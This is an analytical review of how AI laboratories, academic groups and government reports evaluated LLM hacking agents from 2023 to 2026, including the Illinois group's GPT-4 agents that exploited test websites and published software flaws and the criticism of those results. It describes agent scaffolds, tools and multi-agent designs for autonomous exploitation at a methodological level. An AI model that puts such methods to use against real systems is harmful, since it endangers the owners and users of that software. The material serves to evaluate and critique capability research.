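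A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic chose this low standard deliberately because it thought a developer could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass a given task about half the time. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change a great deal.

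OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI promised to track four kinds of catastrophic risk, with cybersecurity first on the list, and to rate each as low, medium, high or critical. The four cyber levels depend on how much of an attack the model can do:

- At low, the model helps only with tasks that need no programming, such as translation or analysing stolen data.
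- At medium, it makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by halving the time these take.
- At high, it can develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy.
- At critical, it can do the same for any software, or devise and execute new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when it has only a general goal.

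OpenAI said it would not deploy a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, or continue to develop one whose risk remained critical. These are far more precise commitments than the ones the companies had made in July, but OpenAI did not yet have matching tests to offer. It gave four sample tests, all for a model with a low rating and all labelled as illustrations:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice quiz based on penetration testers' reports.
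2. Security professionals look for flaws in badly configured web servers, with and without the model's help.
3. The model tries to make sense of deliberately scrambled code.
4. People in a CTF contest use a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on a vulnerable machine.

The scores were placeholders, written as X and Y. None of the four tests has a model attack a target on its own, which OpenAI would need to measure for a high rating. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and said that the study of catastrophic risks from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It has since reported numerical scores. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

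### Where the laboratories got their ideas

| Document | Date | Cyber tests | Sources for the cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | March 2023 | Red-teaming by experts | None |
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | A proposal, without tasks | GPT-4 system card |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Red-teaming, without tasks | None |
| Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | Red-teaming by experts and sample agent tasks | ARC's advice and earlier evaluations |
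| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | Four illustrations | None |

None of these cyber passages cites an academic paper on hacking agents, and in March and May 2023 there were hardly any to cite. Anthropic and OpenAI could have cited PentestGPT in their policies that autumn and winter, but not doing so is only weak evidence that nobody at either company had read it. But the sources they acknowledge are mostly their own earlier work and ARC's, which fits a programme that grew out of AI safety.

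Given these dates, academic hacking agents cannot have caused the leading laboratories to start testing for hacking, but academics may still have influenced which tests the laboratories ran or how much attention hacking received. At the end of 2023, laboratories that wanted to keep their promises still needed tasks they could run on successive models.

### Google DeepMind and the Princeton puzzles

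In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models with three sets of cyber tasks. One set was InterCode-CTF, the Princeton group's collection of 100 puzzles from a computer security contest for school students.

Phuong had also worked on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and led the manipulation project mentioned there. Google DeepMind was therefore already working on dangerous capability evaluations, and its researchers had listed hacking as one such capability, before Yang and colleagues proposed their puzzles.

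Google's own report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), also takes the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues, and describes the tests as an early warning system. The passage probably dates from a 2024 revision, because it covers the later Gemini Advanced. Google gave the models a terminal and a range of CTF tasks. Gemini Ultra and Gemini Advanced solved various entry-level tasks, but every model struggled when a task required longer exploration and planning. In a separate test, the models were notably bad at recognising flaws in source code and at telling which software updates fixed a security problem.

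The planning failures match those academics found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. This agreement makes the finding more credible because Google used different models. The agreement alone is not evidence that Google learned of the problem from the papers, since anyone who watched these models attempt a long task would have noticed it.

The puzzles gave Google DeepMind tests that a program could run and score without an expert's judgement, which the 2023 commitments did not contain. The puzzles ran inside containers, sealed-off software environments that the researchers could reset. The containers mattered because, as Yang and colleagues noted, solving a puzzle can require actions that would permanently damage a real machine. GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 puzzles, so they were neither trivial nor impossible for the models of the time, and they suited the lower end of the difficulty range that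 Shevlane and colleagues had asked for.

A published set of challenges also makes comparison easier. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a later study from Palisade Research, used InterCode-CTF because it had a standardised evaluation framework and earlier researchers had made it prominent. Still, comparing Gemini's results with GPT-4's original 40% would have been rough, because the scaffolds differed and Google DeepMind left out some of the puzzles.

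There were good reasons to leave some puzzles out. The Palisade team also dropped several that it considered unsolvable and fixed minor technical problems in the software. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes ten as faulty, including one whose description gives the wrong name for the supplied file. These errors remained even though Yang and colleagues had solved every puzzle themselves to check that it worked. If GPT-4 failed all ten, its 40 successes would be 44% of the remaining 90. The correction is small, but faulty puzzles matter more when models approach a perfect score, because they can then account for most of the failures.

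The larger problem for a risk assessment is that the puzzles were easy, so a high score would show only that a model could compete with good high-school students. They were also public, although Shevlane and colleagues had recommended keeping some tests private. Researchers still use the set, most recently to test small models that run on a local computer, in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026). Google has moved to harder tests for stronger models, and by the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025) its outside testers were working with simulated company networks.

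Google DeepMind clearly drew on academic work, because it deliberately reused the Princeton group's tasks. The case that this work set the company's priorities is weak. Google DeepMind had other cyber tasks and could have made a similar set without much difficulty, since the puzzles were freely available and had taken the Princeton researchers only hours to solve. The Princeton group probably saved the company some work and gave it a test that outsiders could check.

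## GPT-4 agents against websites and disclosed vulnerabilities, February to June 2024

In the first half of 2024, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three papers on hacking agents that ran on GPT-4. In February, an agent attacked websites the group had built for the test. In April, an agent attacked real software with published flaws, and in June a team of agents attacked similar software without being given a description of the flaw. The April paper is the source of the 87% success rate that later documents on AI risk often repeat. The figure is accurate for that test, but the test covered only 15 flaws, and the agent had five attempts at each and could search the web. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher and former web penetration tester, published detailed objections to the first two papers, and several of them are sound.

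### Websites built to be hacked

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up working websites on isolated machines, with 15 flaws in total. They told GPT-4 to hack the sites without telling it what the flaws were. They rated four flaws as easy, six as medium and five as hard. One easy flaw was a basic SQL injection, in which a visitor's input reaches the site's database as a command. One hard flaw required combining two attacks to make an administrator's browser change a password for the attacker.

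For each flaw, the agent was given a goal, such as stealing private user data, and five attempts to reach it. Each attempt could last ten minutes, the longest run OpenAI's interface allowed. One success was enough, on the reasoning that a real attacker needs only one.

The scaffold took 85 lines of code. It gave the model a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and six public documents about web hacking, none with specific instructions for these sites. In earlier runs, the researchers had seen agents give up on good ideas and get stuck on bad ones. They therefore prompted the model to be creative, follow promising ideas through and try something new after a failure.

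GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) and succeeded in 32 of 75 runs (42.7%). It exploited all four easy flaws, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. Some attacks were long, such as one that extracted data from several database tables and took 44 tool calls on average, including dead ends.

The agent's success rate varied widely between flaws. It succeeded every time on two flaws, once in five attempts on three, and never on four. If its chance of success had been 42.7% on every flaw, it would have exploited about 94% of them within five attempts, compared with the actual 73%. The two flaws it always exploited are textbook examples, and Fang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen them many times in training.

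The documents and the detailed prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. With both removed, GPT-4's success rate within five attempts fell to 13%, or two flaws. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw with the full scaffold, and the eight open models exploited none. The best open model, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack in about a quarter of its runs but did not adjust to the site's responses. Fang and colleagues expected that open models could hack websites with more tuning.

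The group also ran the agent on about 50 live websites. They excluded sites unlikely to have flaws and looked for old ones that seemed unmaintained. The agent found one flaw, which would have let an attacker plant a script in a page. The site held no personal information, and the researchers could not find its owner to report the problem. They do not mention asking any owner for permission, and their statement on avoiding harm covers only the isolated test sites.

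One flaw in 50 sites is a low rate, given that the sites were chosen because they looked neglected, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the others had flaws. Running an ordinary scanner on the same sites would have helped, but the paper reports no such comparison. The paper calls its results the "first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", although Fang and colleagues found no concrete harm from the one live flaw.

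### Real software with published flaws

In April, Fang and colleagues moved to one-day vulnerabilities because they considered earlier targets, including their own, to be toy problems. They collected 15 flaws, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue, where two share a number. The other was ACIDRain, an attack on the databases behind online shops, which two other researchers had published in 2017. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

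Most of the flaws were in web applications, including several WordPress plugins. Others were in a Python package and in container software, which keeps programs on one machine separate. The catalogue listed eight of the 15 as high or critical severity.

The agent was a 91-line ReAct program with a browser, a terminal and web search, and it received the catalogue's description of each flaw. The researchers judged by hand whether each attempt had worked. Of the ten models they ran in the same scaffold, only GPT-4 exploited any of the flaws.

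| Test | Flaws exploited in five attempts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| Only flaws published after GPT-4's training cutoff | 9 of 11 | 82% | 52% to 95% |
| Only flaws published before the cutoff | 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 | 7% | 1% to 30% |
| Each of the nine other models, with the description | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |

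The last column gives Wilson intervals, which follow from the counts. They show how far a score on a few tasks may be from the score on the larger pool that the tasks came from. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 13/15 and *n* = 15, this comes to 0.79 ± 0.17, or about 62% to 96%. So the test is consistent with an agent that can exploit anywhere from about five in eight flaws of this kind to nearly all of them.

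Even this range is too narrow for software in general, because the formula assumes a random sample. Fang and colleagues chose open-source flaws they could reproduce, including some from well-known academic papers. Flaws that are easy for researchers to reproduce may also be easier for an agent to exploit.

GPT-4 succeeded in 30 of 75 runs, or 40%. On the 13 flaws it exploited at least once, it succeeded in 30 of 65 runs, or 46%. The pattern differs from February's. If the agent had had the same 40% chance on every flaw, five attempts at each would have been enough to exploit 92% of them, close to the actual 87%. Apparently the agent was able to exploit most of the April flaws, but its success on any given run depended partly on chance.

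GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended in November 2023, so memory cannot explain most of the result. Its only two failures were also among these 11. In one case, the agent could not operate the application's menus. In the other, the flaw's detailed description was only in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with English instructions.

### What the description contributed

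When the researchers removed the description, GPT-4 exploited one flaw instead of 13. The intervals for the two results do not overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of them. Knowing roughly what was wrong was evidently not enough, so the description must have supplied useful details or a way to look them up.

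Fang and colleagues also report that the agent identified 55.6% of the flaws published after the cutoff. That figure equals five out of nine, but they count 11 such flaws, and five out of 11 would be 45%.

The agent took nearly as many actions without the description (21.3 on average) as with it (24.3), although it had far more to search. Fang and colleagues thought this was partly because of the limit on how much the model could read.

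The researchers also tested ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source tools that penetration testers use, and neither found any of the flaws. The tools could not run on several of the 15 flaws, such as those in Python packages, which weakens the comparison. They also cannot read a description of a flaw, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4 without the descriptions, which exploited one. The gap between the tools' 0% and the 87% GPT-4 achieved with the descriptions mostly shows how much the descriptions helped.

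The comparison between models also has limits. Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", meaning an ability that appears suddenly in larger models, but said this needed more investigation. The other nine models were GPT-3.5 and eight open models, several of them small. The group tested no rival to GPT-4 from Anthropic or Google, so GPT-4's lead may be partly due to the choice of models. The group also reported that the weaker models were much worse at using tools, which would make them fail at almost any agent task.

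### The price of an exploit

The average run in April cost $3.52, with $3.47 for 347,000 input tokens at $10 per million and $0.05 for 1,700 output tokens at $30 per million. Since 40% of runs succeeded, Fang and colleagues divided by 0.4 to get $8.80 per successful exploit. They compared this with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time at $50 an hour, and called the agent 2.8 times cheaper.

Fang and colleagues measured the agent's cost but assumed that an expert would need half an hour. The two costs would be equal if an expert needed about ten and a half minutes, which is plausible when someone has already published a working exploit. The $8.80 leaves out the work of building the agent and checking whether each attack had worked. They said the figures were estimates meant only to show trends. They expected prices to fall and noted that agents, unlike people, are trivial to run in large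 numbers.

The February cost comparison was rougher. Each run cost $4.19 on average, or $9.81 per hacked site at a 42.7% success rate. The group compared this with about $80 for a human, based on their own guess of 20 minutes per check and five checks per site. An expert who recognised the flaw sooner would have cost much less.

### A planner and six specialists

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), the group built the sub-agents it had suggested in April. It divided the work among three kinds of agent:

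1. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and which types of attack look promising.
2. A manager takes the planner's instructions and chooses a specialist. It also reads what earlier specialists found and can send one back with more precise instructions.
3. Six specialists carry out the attacks. Four of them each handle one type of web attack, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist.

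Each specialist has its own prompt, a browser, a terminal and five or six documents. The manager decides when to abandon a specialist's type of attack. This addresses the April agent's tendency to try variations on one attack until it ran out of steps.

Against one content management system, the manager sent the same specialist three times. The first time, it logged in and stopped with a list of ideas. The second time, it exploited a flaw other than the catalogued one. The third time, it found the catalogued flaw as well. The manager then tried database attacks, which failed, but it used what they revealed to direct another specialist to the administration pages.

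The group tested which parts of the design mattered by removing or replacing them. Replacing the specialists with a single generalist cut the success rate per attempt by about half, as did removing the documents. Running the specialists in random order, without the planner and the manager, cut the rate by a factor of 13.

The paper's headline scores changed between versions. In the first version, from June 2024, Zhu and colleagues counted 15 flaws but listed 14. They reported a 53% success rate within five attempts (pass at 5), which fits eight of 15, and gave the success rate per attempt as 33.3% in the results and 18% in the section on costs. The final version of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), from a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, has 14 flaws and reports 42% at pass at 5, presumably six of 14 rounded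 down, and 18% per attempt. These lower figures are better to use because they are consistent with the list of flaws and with each other.

In the final version, the team's success rate within five attempts (pass at 5) was twice that of a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws. The April agent, which had descriptions, had a success rate about 1.8 times the team's. If the team exploited six flaws, the single agent exploited three and the April agent 11, or 79% of those tested.

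The test behind that last number nearly repeats the April one. Four of the 14 flaws had also been in the April set, and the agent had exploited all four then. Even if it did so again, it must have exploited at least seven of the ten new ones. The same group ran both tests, so the replication is not independent, and Zhu and colleagues write that this agent also knew which addresses on the site were vulnerable. The result still makes it less likely that the 87% was a fluke of one small sample.

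The team of agents needed GPT-4 to succeed. With Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, two newer open models, it exploited no vulnerabilities, and Llama refused 31% of the time. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, also exploited none, nor did the security tools ZAP and Metasploit. Using OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 in the team did not improve the results.

| | February | April | June (final version) |
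|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 15 flaws in purpose-built websites | 15 published flaws | 14 published web flaws |
| Description of the flaw | No | Yes | No |
| Pass at 5 | 73% | 87% | 42% |
| Success per attempt | 43% | 40% | 18% |
| Cost per attempt | $4.19 | $3.52 | $4.39 |
| Cost per success | $9.81 | $8.80 | $24.39 |
| Assumed cost of human labour | $80 | $25 | $75 |

The tasks differ, so the top scores do not show a trend in GPT-4's ability. The June score was lower because the agents had to find flaws in real software as well as exploit them, which the April agent had almost never managed without help.

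### Known flaws called zero-days

All 14 flaws in the June test had entries in the public catalogue dated between February and May 2024, so none was a zero-day in the usual sense of a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. Zhu and colleagues defined the term as a flaw unknown to whoever has deployed the software, and acknowledged that usage varies.

Their definition is awkward because the same published flaw would be a zero-day for an owner who had not heard of it and a one-day for an owner who had. In the experiment, the researchers deployed the software themselves and knew about every flaw. The April and June tests differed instead in the information the attacker had.

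There is still a reasonable argument for the label. Every flaw was published after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the researchers checked that the agents did not look the flaws up. The agents therefore had to search for each flaw without knowing what it was, much as they would for an unreported one.

But the task was easier than hunting for unknown flaws. Each target contained at least one known flaw that the researchers could exploit by hand. Zhu and colleagues also tailored the prompts to each flaw, adding necessary information such as a user account. A real attacker would not know whether a target had a flaw. The February test on live websites better reflected this, and the group's earlier agent found one flaw across about 50 sites.

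Zhu and colleagues may have found a real zero-day by accident. On its second visit to the content management system, the specialist exploited a different flaw from the one in the catalogue. They do not say whether this flaw was new or already listed elsewhere.

Readers argued about the term at the time, including in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024). CVE-Bench later kept the group's looser usage. The 42% is best understood as a score for finding and exploiting a known type of flaw in software that certainly has one, so it is weak evidence about how often such agents would discover previously unknown flaws.

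### Rohlf's objections

Within days of the February paper, Rohlf (2024) complained in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a post on his own site, that AI experts unfamiliar with security tools were sensationalising the result. He responded to the April paper in the same way in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), posted on his site on 21 April. The next day, Koshy (2024) recommended the second post to Dailydave, a security mailing list, in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*.

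Rohlf mainly criticized the February paper for comparing GPT-4 only with other language models. Programs such as sqlmap and Burp can already find and exploit many of the same kinds of flaw. Websites tolerate errors well, so these tools try many inputs until one works. Rohlf granted that GPT-4 took about as many actions as he would expect from such tools, or possibly slightly fewer.

He was right that the February results cannot show whether an attacker gains anything from GPT-4. The April paper includes ZAP and Metasploit, possibly in response to his post, although the group does not cite him. By June, one of the specialists could use sqlmap and another could use ZAP, which is closer to how human testers work. The group still did not test sqlmap on its own, and it never tested standard tools on the February websites.

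Rohlf also noticed that, in one example, the agent had read source code showing how the site queried its database. He inferred that the agent had access to the code behind the sites, which attackers usually don't have for a company's own website. The paper describes the test sites too briefly to confirm this or rule it out.

**Public exploits.** The April agent could search the web, and Rohlf found existing exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. He concluded that GPT-4 was probably collecting and running other people's work, which made it an "intelligent scanner and crawler" rather than something that could write exploits by itself.

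This is his most important point. Testing on flaws disclosed after the training cutoff rules out memory, but an agent with web search can still look up a solution published the day before. Such lookups would also help explain why the description made such a difference, because an agent that has a flaw's name can search for it. Fang and colleagues had stressed that attackers often have to work out the steps themselves, but the steps were apparently available for most of the flaws they tested.

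Rohlf showed that public exploits existed, but not that the agent used them. Confirming that would require the records of the agent's runs, which the group did not publish. He also searched after the experiment, so some of the exploits may have been published after the agent's runs. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, and for at least two of them he did not report a public exploit.

The other models had the same web search and exploited nothing, so they could not adapt a published exploit to a running system, even if an expert would find that easy. An attacker would have web access too, so the result still measures what the whole agent could do to unpatched software. It does not show that GPT-4 could turn a description into an exploit unaided.

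Rohlf tried to test that directly by giving GPT-4 only the catalogue description of a flaw. GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This was an informal check on one flaw, without an agent's tools, so it is not strong evidence either. A proper test would have repeated the April experiment with the description but without web search.

In June, Zhu and colleagues reported that they had "manually ensured" that agents did not search for the flaws. This nearly answers Rohlf's objection for the June results, but not for the April ones. The June test also differed from April's because the agents received no descriptions of the flaws. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), which evaluated 20 agents, still found significant challenges in turning reports of real web flaws into working exploits. This suggests that Rohlf was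 right to doubt that the problem was solved.

Rohlf pointed out that finding one flaw across about 50 live websites was a poor result, especially since the researchers had picked older sites. He went too far in calling that flaw unexploitable. Fang and colleagues had written that the site held no personal information and that they found no concrete harm, which does not mean the flaw was unexploitable. But he was right that the result gives little support to the claim about hacking websites in the paper's title.

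**Withheld prompts and code.** The group did not publish its prompts or its agents' code, and Rohlf argued that this made its conclusions impossible to check. He wrote that the attacks were well known and that openness would help defenders more than criminals, because criminals probably already had similar tools.

Fang and colleagues wrote in the papers that they regarded withholding details as normal practice in security research, and they offered the prompts to researchers on request. In April they added that OpenAI had asked them not to publish the details. These reasons are understandable for the prompts, which a criminal could have used directly, but less convincing for the records of individual runs. The group could have shared those records in edited form, and they would have settled the question about web search.

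The group had the same problem with other people's work. In April, Fang and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind's agents seemed to do much worse than theirs. They guessed that the prompt was the reason but could not check, because Google DeepMind had not released the details. In 2025, Kang's group addressed part of the complaint by publishing CVE-Bench, which has tasks that anyone can run.

Rohlf also thought the papers fed a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and that someone must control them. He expected models to help defenders far more than attackers. His criticism of the experiments cannot establish that, and the papers' warnings also went beyond their results. He was judging the models of early 2024, so the progress of later models does not show that he misread these papers.

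### Why the group did the work

In February, Fang and colleagues justified their research by writing that people had speculated about hacking agents but that little was known about what such agents could do. They said they knew of no systematic work on the subject, and they did not cite PentestGPT, InterCode-CTF or Happe and Cito's experiments, all of which had appeared in 2023. In April, they wrongly cited Happe and Cito as an example of a chatbot that helps a human, although Happe and Cito's script had attacked a machine by itself.

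The gap was real, though narrower than the group described. None of the 2023 authors had tested a range of recently published flaws in real software. But the group seems to have come to the subject by studying the dangers of models, before it studied penetration testing. In 2023, its members had published papers on getting language models to produce harmful output and on removing GPT-4's safeguards with further training.

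Their recommendations fit that background. In all three papers, they asked the companies that provide language models to think carefully about deploying them. In the February paper, they also hoped to start a discussion about releasing open models responsibly, although the open models they tested had exploited nothing. Unlike Happe and Cito and the PentestGPT team, they did not propose a tool for security testers. Zhu and colleagues thought that agents might help penetration testers test more often, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

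The group wanted its results to affect how companies release and deploy models, but the three papers contain no call for laboratories to start testing for hacking ability. OpenAI already had a cybersecurity category in its safety policy two months before the first paper came out.

The group told OpenAI about its findings before publishing in February and again before publishing in April. OpenAI asked the group to withhold the April prompts, which shows that somebody there read the work and took it seriously enough to respond, but not that OpenAI changed its own tests.

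### What the funding changes

Open Philanthropy paid for part of the research in the February and June papers, according to their acknowledgements. The April paper lists no funder. The acknowledgements do not give the amount or the other funders, or show whether Open Philanthropy asked for hacking experiments or supported a group that already wanted to do them.

The funding is no reason to distrust the scores, because the group also reported results that weaken the case for alarm. These include that the success rate fell to 7% without a vulnerability description and that the agent found only one vulnerability on live websites. The group's work has weaknesses, such as small samples and missing comparisons, but these are common in this literature, including in papers with other funders. The boldest claims are mostly in the titles and conclusions, and readers can check them against the tables.

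The funding matters when describing this research as academic. The authors worked at a university, except for one co-author on the June paper who lists no university affiliation, but a foundation with an existing interest in AI risk partly funded the February and June papers. An AI-safety organisation that cites either paper's results is therefore relying on evidence that people already worried about the dangers of AI helped to pay for. The acknowledgements do not establish this for the April paper, which reported the 87% figure, although all four of its authors also worked on the other two.

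Open Philanthropy supported the February research before it could know the results, which also makes it less likely that the papers gave AI-safety funders the idea that agents might hack. The papers could still have changed how seriously others took the danger, since a number from a university group is easier to cite than a funder's concern. The 87% figure was far more convenient to cite than the 40% or the 7% reported alongside it.

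## How AI-risk and policy documents cited the papers, 2024–2026

Official reports on AI risk began citing exploitation agents within three months of the University of Illinois group's first paper. They mostly used the papers as examples of a risk that governments had already listed, and none of the official passages that cite the group's work repeats its 73% or 87% success rates. Those figures spread through news articles and academic surveys, which often omitted the test conditions. The official reports were generally more careful but also contained errors, including one about zero-days that also appears in an academic survey.

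### The interim report of May 2024

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chaired it, and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

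The section on cyberattacks cites four papers on hacking agents to support the claim that AI systems can carry out basic security challenges and narrow tasks by themselves, "such as hacking a highly insecure website". The four are PentestGPT, AutoAttacker, *LLMs as Hackers* and the February 2024 paper in which Fang and colleagues attacked websites. The researchers had built those websites with flaws, so "highly insecure" is a fair description. But PentestGPT does not support the claim, because a person carried out every instruction it wrote.

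Bengio's group cites the website paper again as evidence that models cannot manage multi-step tasks that need long-range planning. This slightly understates the paper's result, since some of the agent's successful attacks were long.

The section's only figure also comes from the website paper. Its caption describes a "novice hacker" giving the model textbooks and other security information and asking it to attack a site. The figure suggests that such an agent reduces the skill an attacker needs, but the experiment did not measure this because Fang and colleagues did not test novices. They chose the documents and wrote the detailed prompt themselves, and GPT-4 did far worse without those materials.

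Bengio's group cited some of the papers in its report but found no "substantial evidence" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The report would probably have covered hacking without the papers, since the UK government had included cyberattacks in its October 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. Its section on hacking does not cite the April paper on one-day vulnerabilities, which had come out only a month earlier.

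Bengio's group also committed to citing only high-quality sources, which by its criteria should engage thoroughly with earlier research and describe their methods clearly. The website paper fits these criteria poorly, since Fang and colleagues cited none of the 2023 work on hacking agents and withheld their prompts and code. Another criterion is influence among scientists, which favours papers that are already famous.

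### From single examples to trends

The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. According to its cyber section, AI could carry out only simple attacks before the interim report, but researchers had since achieved better results. The first example is that teams of language-model agents can find "previously unknown ('zero-day') vulnerabilities", although not very complicated ones. The wording closely matches that of the June 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues.

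The flaws in that test were new to the agents but already listed in the public catalogue. The report includes a caveat about the flaws' difficulty but wrongly presents them as new discoveries. The same section describes Google's Big Sleep agent finding a "previously unknown" flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. That flaw was new, so using the same wording for both makes two very different achievements look alike.

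A more carefully worded passage from the report, quoted in TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, states that AI has exploited some flaws on its own and discovered a previously unknown one "with human assistance". The second claim probably refers to Big Sleep.

Since May, the report's writers had come to consider AI significantly better at finding flaws, but much of their evidence came from Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and fix flaws. They still rated AI's success at hacking systems and networks as low to moderate and judged that models could not beat human experts. They would probably have reached the same conclusion without Zhu and colleagues' paper, which supplied one example.

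Academic work had more influence on how the reports measured progress. The January 2025 edition replaced the picture of one website attack with a chart of scores over time. On tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of flaws, compared with 21% for GPT-4o a few months earlier. The chart also includes scores on OpenAI's own puzzles and on Cybench, an academic set of professional-level CTF tasks. Its caption describes the Cybench scores as "vulnerability detection rates", although they measure how many puzzles a model solved.

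The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, charts results on four benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym (which is built on known flaws in real software). Its text does not describe any of the 2023 and 2024 demonstrations individually. The report also warns that controlled tests give only limited insight into real attacks. For example, one AI system placed in the top 3% in the 2025 edition of picoCTF, the school contest that supplied the InterCode-CTF puzzles, but solved nothing in a professional contest.

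The 2026 report also found strong evidence from real attacks that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but noted that no attack known as of February had been autonomous from start to finish. It added that outsiders had reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. At least one of these outsiders, XBOW, builds hacking agents commercially.

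The 2026 report also describes one result differently in its summary and its body. The summary says an AI agent identified 77% of vulnerabilities "in real software" and placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The body attributes the 77% to a system in the AI Cyber Challenge and says the organisers had planted the flaws being counted. It does not mention the ranking. Because a ranking against mostly human teams is hard to reconcile with a contest between AI systems, the summary may have merged two competitions.

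### Who the international reports cite

All three editions mark some references, apparently those from companies, with an asterisk, which allows a simple comparison of their cyber sections. The comparison counts each source once per section, including sources for figures, tables and boxes. The 2025 count omits the section's opening paragraphs and the 2026 count omits its closing lines, so both totals may be slightly low.

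| Edition | Sources | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| January 2025 | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| February 2026 | 92 | 32 | 35% |

Sources without an asterisk include universities, governments and think tanks. The interim report's reference list allows a finer breakdown into 13 academic sources, five from companies and two from governments. The academic sources include a report from a Georgetown University think tank. Only two of the company sources are papers from leading AI laboratories, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. The government sources are an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the website of the AI Cyber Challenge. The interim report marks that website with an asterisk, although a US defence agency runs the competition and the 2025 edition cites the agency without one. Counting the website as a government source lowers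 the 2024 company share to 25%.

The number of sources more than quadrupled from the first edition to the last, while the company share rose only a little. The rise since January 2025 comes from the 2026 report's table of attack trends, which relies heavily on companies' accounts of attacks they have seen. Eleven sources appear only in that table, and nine of them have an asterisk. Without these 11, the company share in 2026 would be 28%.

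The companies' role changed, however. In 2024, the documents cited mostly research papers. By 2025, they also cited OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own models. In 2026, they used companies' reports as evidence that attackers were using AI, which laboratory experiments cannot show. They still relied mainly on outside benchmarks to track the progress of AI's abilities, and three of the four benchmarks in the 2026 chart come from sources without an asterisk.

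Some benchmark builders had ties to the reports. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, was a senior adviser to the interim report and later co-wrote the CyberGym paper. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute was in the interim report's writing group, and another benchmark in the 2026 chart has a co-author with the same surname. It is normal for experts to advise governments, but some of the benchmarks may have reached the reports through these people as well as through published papers.

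### The US report on open models

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, published a report on models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are available for anyone to download. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. The report's chapter *Public Safety* considers the danger that such models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Executive Order 14110 had named automated exploitation as a risk before the Illinois papers came out.

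NTIA cites two of the group's papers, both in footnotes. It cites the April paper for the suggestion that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on hacking tasks, could help attackers. The paper does not support this, because Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 tools and a prompt but did not train it further.

In the other footnote, NTIA quotes the February paper as "initial evidence" that some closed models can hack websites and find flaws in real ones. NTIA correctly notes that the evidence concerns closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, but doesn't mention that the agent found only one flaw on live sites. It balances the paper in the same footnote with a British government assessment that any near-term benefit would go mainly to already capable attackers.

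NTIA's chapter cites both papers but omits the finding most relevant to its subject, that every open model in the February and April tests failed. That finding was direct evidence about the models NTIA was assessing, although it would not have shown that open models were safe, since later ones could improve.

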